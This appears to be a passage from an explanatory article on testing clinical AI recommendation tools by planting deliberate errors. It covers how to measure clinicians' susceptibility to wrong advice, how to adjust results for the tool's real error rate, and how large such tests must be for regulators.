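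Software updates are a harder problem because a test of one version may reveal little about the next. ChatGPT's advice on the chest pain case, for example, changed after the experiment. Developers could repeat a small test after each major change, but they and the regulator would have to agree on what counts as major.

### What a test with planted errors would measure

The antidepressant and simulated ward experiments show how to test clinicians with deliberately wrong recommendations. A developer could adapt this approach by recruiting the tool's intended users and having them treat realistic cases. Some cases would come with no recommendation, some with a correct one and some with a wrong one. Different clinicians would see different versions of each case, so that easy cases would not skew the comparison.

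The errors should range from extreme to subtle and include omissions. Festor and colleagues recommend using a panel of specialists, legal documents or both to decide which recommendations count as unsafe. Some correct recommendations should be surprising, to show whether clinicians reject good advice just because it is unusual.

The main results would be:

- how much more often clinicians prescribe something dangerous after a wrong recommendation than with no recommendation
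- how often they reject a correct recommendation that is better than their own choice
- how far they move towards a wrong dose, even if they reject it
- how long each decision takes

The comparison with no recommendation matters because clinicians make some dangerous choices unaided, and those should not be attributed to the tool. After the last case, the researchers could also ask participants which recommendations they had thought were wrong, what they would have preferred, and why they had not acted on any doubts. The answers would help show which of the four steps had failed. Asking earlier might make participants more suspicious of the recommendations in the remaining cases.

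Studies that plant errors in a tool's recommendations need enough errors to analyze, so their results need adjusting for how often the real tool is wrong. A hospital could estimate that rate by running the tool on current patients without showing its output to the clinicians treating them, and having specialists review the recommendations.

Suppose a tool gives a wrong recommendation for one patient in 500, and each wrong recommendation raises the chance of a dangerous prescription by 17 percentage points (both numbers are invented). Its 20 errors per 10,000 patients would then cause about 3.4 dangerous prescriptions (20 × 0.17). The tool would make prescribing safer overall only if its correct advice prevented more dangerous prescriptions than that.

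This estimate may be too optimistic. People who see a wrong recommendation every few minutes are likely to stay alert, while a doctor who has seen 499 correct ones may stop checking. A test with rarer errors would be more realistic but would need many more decisions.

A regulator would also have to set a pass mark, and a strict one requires a large test. If each clinician saw one planted error and every one of them caught it, the test would need 59 clinicians to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such errors get through, and 299 to show that fewer than 1% do. The simulated ward, with 38 physicians and two dangerous recommendations each, would have been too small to meet the 1% standard even if the physicians had caught every error.
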